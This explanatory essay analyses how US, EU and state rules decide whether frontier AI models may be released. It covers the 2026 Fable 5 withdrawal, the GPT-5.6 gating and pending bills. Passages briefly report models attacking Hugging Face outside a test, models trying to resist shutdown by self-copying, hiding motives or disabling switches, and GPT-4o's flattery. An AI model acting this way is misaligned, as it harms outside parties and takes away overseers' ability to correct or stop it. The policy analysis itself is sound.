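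Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but postponed the signing hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the presidential adviser David Sacks had all just spoken to him, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks then secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump approved the new version once he felt enough of the industry accepted it.

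The length matters because careful testing is slow. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months, which 90 days would just have covered. The government also wanted to do more of the testing itself, which is likely to take longer. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that agencies had previously relied on companies to explain what a model could do, but now felt ready to test it on their own. However, a long review would keep defenders waiting for a useful tool, and a voluntary review achieves nothing if developers refuse it because it takes too long.

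### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

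The government then learned that researchers had found a way past a safeguard. On the evening of Friday, June 12, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The same day, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration as relying on voluntary cooperation from developers.

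The controls reversed the default for these two models. Until June 12, Anthropic could sell Fable unless someone stopped it. After that date, if the government did nothing, both models stayed off the market, and Anthropic had to persuade officials to let them return. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so Anthropic did not know exactly what it had to show.

Anthropic argued that the finding added very little risk, because other public models could already do the same things. It warned that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer can yet guarantee that nobody will get past its safeguards, so a government that withdrew a model after every such finding would be requiring proof of safety rather than an acceptable level of risk.

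The administration still had a serious reason to act. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which by Anthropic's account could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A small gap in those safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted reports that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to the model. Officials who feared this could reasonably want a few days to check, since a successful attack on a power grid, unlike a suspension of Anthropic's service, could not be undone.

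Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 after nearly three weeks. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with tests, and computing power for government research.

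According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the withdrawal was probably a false stop, though officials could not have been sure on June 12. A source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*) that an agreed way to judge how severe such findings are might have avoided the controls altogether. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft one. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could learn it. The first score measures marginal risk, the main point in dispute.

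### GPT-5.6 and the disputed "green light"

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on June 26.

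Accounts of the government's role in choosing those companies differ slightly. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

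CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. This was close to the 14 days companies had reportedly wanted in May.

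Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and any testing is voluntary. The White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

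Both accounts can be true. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for permission, but it had just seen the government take a rival's models off the market, and it had good reason to find out whether officials were satisfied before it launched. The defaults in June were as follows:

| | If the government said nothing | Who had to persuade whom |
|---|---|---|
| The order of June 2 | The developer could release its model | Nobody had to persuade anyone |
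| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after June 12 | Both models stayed off the market | Anthropic had to persuade the government |
| GPT-5.6 after June 26 | OpenAI could legally release it, but waited | In practice, OpenAI had to satisfy the government |

### How a threat reverses a default

A threat of later action can turn a default proceed into a default halt in practice, even if the rule's wording stays the same. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a model in the six months before a newer one replaces it. Waiting 14 days for officials to finish testing would cost it about $77 million in sales. If it launched without waiting and the government then forced it to withdraw the model, it would lose $300 million, including losses from customers who moved to a rival. The company should wait if it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above about 26%, assuming that waiting removes this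 risk.

Before June 12, the company might have put that chance at 5% and launched. After seeing what happened to Fable, it might estimate 40% and wait. The law is the same in both cases, but now the company doesn't release the model if the government says nothing.

With the same figures, a 30-day review would cost $164 million, and the company would accept it only if the chance of withdrawal were above about 55%. A 90-day review would cost $493 million, more than the withdrawal would, so the company would never wait that long. By bargaining for a shorter review, the industry may therefore have made it easier for the government to enforce it informally.

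This kind of gate has weaknesses that a formal one can avoid. A regulator that refuses a licence usually has to state its reasons, and the applicant can appeal. An official who only makes a request has made no formal decision for the company to challenge. There is also no published standard the company can meet to protect itself, so it may have to keep making changes until officials seem content. And the threat works only on a company that has a lot to lose and believes the government will act.

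### The unpublished framework

The administration completed a framework under the order in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments.

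Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed on the August meetings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. If these limits apply to the developer's own staff, the review also acts as a gate before internal use.

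Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant, because reviewers test almost the same model that customers will use. But a company that learns of a serious fault at that stage has less time to fix it, and may already have promised customers a launch date.

The framework excludes open models, although nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The exclusion does little harm as long as open models are much weaker than the best closed ones, and it protects outside researchers and small companies from delay. But if an open model became as good at hacking as Mythos, the review would not cover it.

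### Objections from the left and the right

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to every other developer. Thierer, a free-market critic, had already complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" on the day Trump signed the order. Senator Bernie Sanders accepted that the review was voluntary and objected that it would therefore do almost nothing to protect Americans. The events of June support Thierer's view better than Sanders's, at least for the largest companies.

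Both sides also fear that officials will abuse their discretion. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's power to decide which models qualify could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. The Center for American Progress says a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay one company while letting a competitor launch.

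There is no public evidence that officials acted against Fable to punish Anthropic. They also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. But they sent OpenAI a request before GPT-5.6 launched and sent Anthropic an order after Fable launched, and outsiders can't tell whether the risks justified the difference.

Secrecy makes these suspicions hard to settle. The government has good reason to classify the hacking test, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But the order requires officials to classify only the test, so they could still publish who makes each decision, on what grounds and by when.

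The secrecy also favours established companies. The companies officials invited to the August meetings know what the reviewers want, while others have to guess. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers. Many of them will probably escape the review because their models are less advanced. But a small company whose next model might qualify can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, and investors may prefer a rival that has seen them.

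The scope may be too narrow as well. The order's test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but helped novices make a pathogen might not qualify. The August definition mentions national security risks in general, which could include biology, but the public cannot check whether it does. The White House defended a limited scope when Trump signed the order, saying that oversight of all new models would harm free speech and innovation.

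The government may also have too few people to do the reviews well. Axios reported in July that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI plans. If several developers submitted models in the same month, officials would have to rush the tests or let a queue form, as the EPA did with new chemicals.

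The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Several bills in Congress deal with parts of this problem. The Center and Anthropic mainly object to the lack of public rules for using the power to halt a release, whereas Thierer objects to officials having that much control at all.

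### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29 the administration announced an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the announcement, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Microsoft attended the August meeting but is not among the six.

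The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

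These commitments could give reviewers better evidence, but they don't create another gate. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and no published commitment makes a release wait for their findings. The companies have an extra month after hiring an auditor to adopt the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standard to apply. If an auditor reported a serious fault just before a launch, the company would still decide whether to go ahead, knowing that the government could respond with export controls as it did in June.

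## Rules and proposals that combine the two defaults

Officials had to use export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to stop Anthropic's models in June. Legislators in Europe, California, New York and Washington, as well as the head of Anthropic, have tried to design more deliberate controls. Most of their rules and proposals apply a default halt to one part of the decision and a default proceed to another.

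### Four ways to divide the decision

A rule can divide models by capability, so that weaker models are deployed unless someone objects and stronger ones wait for approval. Most developers can then deploy without waiting, but someone has to test whether each model is above the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even once in a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 out of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and would then stay under the rule for weaker models.

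A rule can also apply different defaults depending on how widely the model is available. Staff or a few vetted customers may use the model unless someone objects, while public release requires approval. This works only if the developer can contain the model during the limited release.

A rule can divide the two defaults by time, switching from one to the other on a set date. A waiting period delays a model's release, and a temporary emergency order suspends a model already in use. In both cases, if officials don't act before the hold expires, the model can be released or returned to use.

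Finally, a rule can require the developer to satisfy itself that a model is safe enough before releasing it, without making it wait for the regulator, who can step in later. Legislators have favoured this arrangement, probably because it needs no large agency. However, the rule is only as strict as the developer's judgment unless someone checks that judgment in time.

### The European code of practice

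The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the accompanying code of practice as a voluntary tool for meeting those duties. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had drafted it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

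*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs it to first write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company then identifies the large-scale risks from its model, analyses each one and compares the results with its criteria. It must finish this assessment before it puts the model on the market. If it doesn't find the risks acceptable, it must add safeguards and start the assessment again. The commitment covers development and use as well as sale, according to the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

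The company also reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give the office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework, and later a report on each model. It does not need the office's approval before launching a model.

The code has no separate rule for inconclusive evidence, but a company may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, so a company that can't reach a conclusion has to hold the model. This is a default halt with the developer as judge. But the company also writes its own criterion, and the wording can change the outcome. In the invented company's 40-volunteer biology trial, the best estimate was that the model raised novices' success to 1.5 times, with a plausible range up to 2.5 times. The company would have to wait if its criterion were "we can show that the model gives novices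 less than double the success", but could launch if it were "our best estimate is less than double".

A safety margin can close part of this gap. The *Safety Security Framework*, an example that METR modelled on the code, applies larger margins where measurements are more uncertain. With a 30% margin, the invented company would have to hold the model because its best estimate is not below 1.4.

The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess, but the only stated consequence is that companies should take account of trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. A company could fully comply and still launch a model on thin evidence.

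Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. If it does nothing, a model stays on the market, but it can demand access to the model to evaluate it and can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Doubt therefore has opposite effects before and after launch. Before launch, a company that follows the code must hold back a model if it can't decide. Afterwards, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its own evaluation before it can ask for safeguards against a large-scale risk. A company that dismisses its doubts too easily can shift a burden of proof to the Commission that the company should have carried.

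### California and New York

California and New York both enacted AI laws that were less strict than the bills their legislatures first passed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the rewrite removed the ban.

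| Law | What the developer must do | If the state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Assess whether the model could cause or enable a mass-casualty attack or similar harm, and hold it if the risk is unreasonable | The developer releases the model once it has satisfied itself |
| RAISE as first passed | Write and follow a safety plan, and hold the model if it creates an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The developer releases the model once it has satisfied itself |
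| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model's risks by the time of release | The developer releases the model unless its own framework forbids it |
| RAISE as enacted | Much the same as under SB 53, with faster reporting of serious incidents | The developer releases the model unless its own framework forbids it |

None of the four texts makes a developer wait for a state official. The two abandoned texts would have set a legal limit on risk, while the two that survived let each company set its own. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a standard common to all companies.

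Even the stricter texts would have had little effect when a result was inconclusive. To punish a release under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to convince a court that the risk was unreasonable. With a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.5 times, the state would probably have lost. It would have had a better case against a developer that had run no tests, because the bill separately required an assessment. Under SB 53, an inconclusive result stops a release only if the company has promised to stop in that case, and the company can withdraw the promise if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

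*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends the law's choice of disclosure. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to address this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It leaves companies to manage their own risks but gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. This is a reasonable use of a default proceed while nobody knows what to require, but the evidence helps only if somebody later acts on it. The report calls the law a first step and expects many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its release.

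### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei used to make a similar argument for disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the main dangers. He now thinks models such as Claude Mythos have made the risks clear enough for binding rules, and he compares frontier models to aircraft.

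Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

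The proposal contains a default halt for missing evidence, because a developer that skipped the tests would be breaking the law. It is less clear about inconclusive evidence. In one passage, Amodei would have the government block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But in his list of specific measures, the government may block a model if it determines that the model presents "unacceptable risks", which puts the burden on the government. In its October review of Anthropic's own models, for example, METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low but could not confidently rule out misalignment. The government might have blocked those models under the first wording but would have allowed them under the second.

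Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. He also worries that officials might favour their political friends. He would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't specify them. A drawback of this narrow scope is that the testers would never examine a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

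Anthropic also has an interest in a compulsory gate. It said it dropped its promise to pause because rivals might not stop, and a compulsory gate would make them stop too. Its request may also raise concerns about regulatory capture, since Anthropic can pay for the tests it wants to make mandatory.

Amodei takes nearly the opposite view of products that AI may help invent. He wants drug regulators to prepare to approve drugs faster, since AI may produce more and better medicines than the present system can handle. The two positions are consistent under the prediction that AI itself is more likely to surprise regulators than the drugs it designs are.

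### Two bills in Congress

House members introduced two bills on July 23, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte, mostly resembles the state laws but adds an emergency power. A developer would publish a report on each new model before or at release, and nobody would have to approve it. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also hire an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

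The assessor would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. This test is the same as the release threshold, but assessors would report on their own schedule, at least every six months, and developers could launch a model without waiting for a report. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary.

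The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use by staff. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A suspension order also requires that the risk be present or impending. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

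The bill is therefore a default proceed, and the developer can generally go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive. But it allows a short default halt when officials are alarmed and not yet sure. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment, but would then have to justify any longer order. This sequence is sensible for a risk like the gap in Fable's safeguards, which officials and Anthropic resolved in less than three weeks. It is less useful for questions in biology that take longer to settle, because a model may be dangerous for months before anyone can prove it.

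The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to informal requests like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6. An official could still try to avoid this restriction by giving another reason, such as Chinese access to the model.

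Critics have faulted both the FRONTIER Act and an earlier draft. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. A safety group complained that the earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development, which the conservative congressman Chip Roy called a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The new bill would override only state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August a Democratic congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models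 during tests. The bill as introduced lets the secretary suspend a model's development but sets no containment rules in advance.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very expensive AI systems to be able to shut those systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, or a milder measure, after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in losses without anyone intending it.

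This is a default proceed until an incident and a default halt afterwards. Before an incident, the secretary cannot order a shutdown, however worrying the evidence. After an order, the system stays off unless the company wins a reversal.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", so it may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited that breach in support of the bill. The government could argue that the models had left the test by the time they attacked an outsider. A short amendment could settle whether the exclusion applies in such cases, which the current text leaves unclear.

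Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the more basic objection that capable models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Models have already tried all three. A legal power to order a shutdown is of little use if the switch doesn't work. The bill would require companies to maintain a switch and officials to check that a company had carried out an order, but it wouldn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand. TechRepublic also notes that businesses would lose a system they depend on. The bill would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to fall back on an earlier version.

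Neither bill has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee the day Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Expected harm at each level of access

A developer can give access to staff first, then vetted customers, then everyone, but none of these texts sets a different burden of proof for each level. Anterola and colleagues estimated how much harm a very capable model would do through cybercrime at each level, using Claude Mythos Preview as their example.

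They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to sabotage by states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of extra attempts AI would make possible by the chance of success and the loss per success. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra 16 million attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. For attacks on large companies, they assumed a 60% success rate, because Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

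They then adjusted the total for who could use the model:

| Who has access | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through servers with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

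They compared these figures with a limit of $1 billion a year, taken from SB 53, and concluded that, for the most advanced models in June 2026, only internal use clearly fell within it. The estimate for vetted customers is also below $1 billion, but it rests on a guess that vetting and monitoring remove more than 99% of the exposure. These controls would have to remove about 98.5% to meet the limit, and no developer has published an audit showing that its controls remove that much.

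The researchers acknowledge the estimate's weaknesses. They assumed the figures for each kind of access and chose those for the ten kinds of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. SB 53's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the study adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, where that help is probably greatest. Removing all the harm from those attacks would still leave about $18 billion for a model that anyone could use. A second method of estimating the success rate against large companies gave 8.4% instead of 60%. The researchers warn against using the numbers to decide on a release, and they found too little evidence to produce a comparable figure for biology.

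The study has two further problems for a gate's designer. It estimates that a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it. The limit would therefore have kept much weaker models from the public as well, and most of the $67.9 billion may be harm that people can already do with older ones. Mythos Preview itself adds closer to $18 billion, which is still well above the limit. The study also counts only harm by people who misuse a model, so its figure for internal use leaves out harm from a model that attacks outsiders by itself during a test, as happened to Hugging Face.

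The dollar figures are weak evidence, but the size of the drop between the third and fourth rows is informative. If vetting works roughly as well as the researchers assume, a developer could let vetted customers use a model unless someone objects, and require positive evidence before opening it to everyone. An auditor can measure whether vetting works that well.

### Clocks, waivers and reasons

Rules with the same default can produce opposite results because of details that rarely attract attention, such as which event starts a deadline. Suppose a developer gives notice of a model on June 1 under a 30-day review, but reviewers can't use the model until June 11. If the deadline runs from the notice, reviewers have only 20 days with the model. Counting from the day they get access gives them all 30 and gives the developer a reason to provide access sooner.

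If developers can release a model once the review deadline passes, protection also depends on the reviewer's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for this reason. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and four developers submitted models at once, two models would be released without a completed evaluation.

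Rules differ on whether an incomplete file stops the review clock. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market largely because an incomplete application did stop it. If a developer leaves out the tests of its model with the safeguards removed, a reviewer who can stop the clock waits for them, while one who can't has to find other grounds for objecting before the deadline. To keep a reviewer from stopping the clock repeatedly over new gaps, the rule can list what a file must contain and give the reviewer, say, one week to name everything that is missing.

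Holds can also expire. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time. These limits protect developers from orders that officials forget to lift. But if the secretary suspended a model because of a biological risk that a nine-month laboratory trial could settle, the secretary would have to issue a final order and renew it twice before the results arrived, each time with little new evidence. If the secretary missed a date, the model could return. Shutdowns under the AI Kill Switch Act don't expire, which protects the public from such lapses. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and a request that goes unanswered for five days counts as refused. The system then stays off until the secretary reverses the decision or a court intervenes.

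Waivers can quietly undo a requirement. The European code requires outside evaluators, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Suppose outsiders test one model, and the company then releases five more, each 10% more capable than the last and compared only with its predecessor. The fifth is about 61% more capable than the model outsiders tested. Requiring companies to compare every new model with an independently tested one would prevent this drift. The second exemption lets a company benefit from a shortage of evaluators, so someone else should decide whether one was available.

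Publishing reasons lets other developers learn what the standard is and lets the public judge whether officials applied it fairly. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, its letter gave no details. If officials had instead used a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, they would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for it and anything the company could do to fix the problem, and send a copy to Congress within three days. But the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Because the restrictions on Fable lasted only 18 days, the public might have seen the decision to lift them but never the reasons for imposing them.
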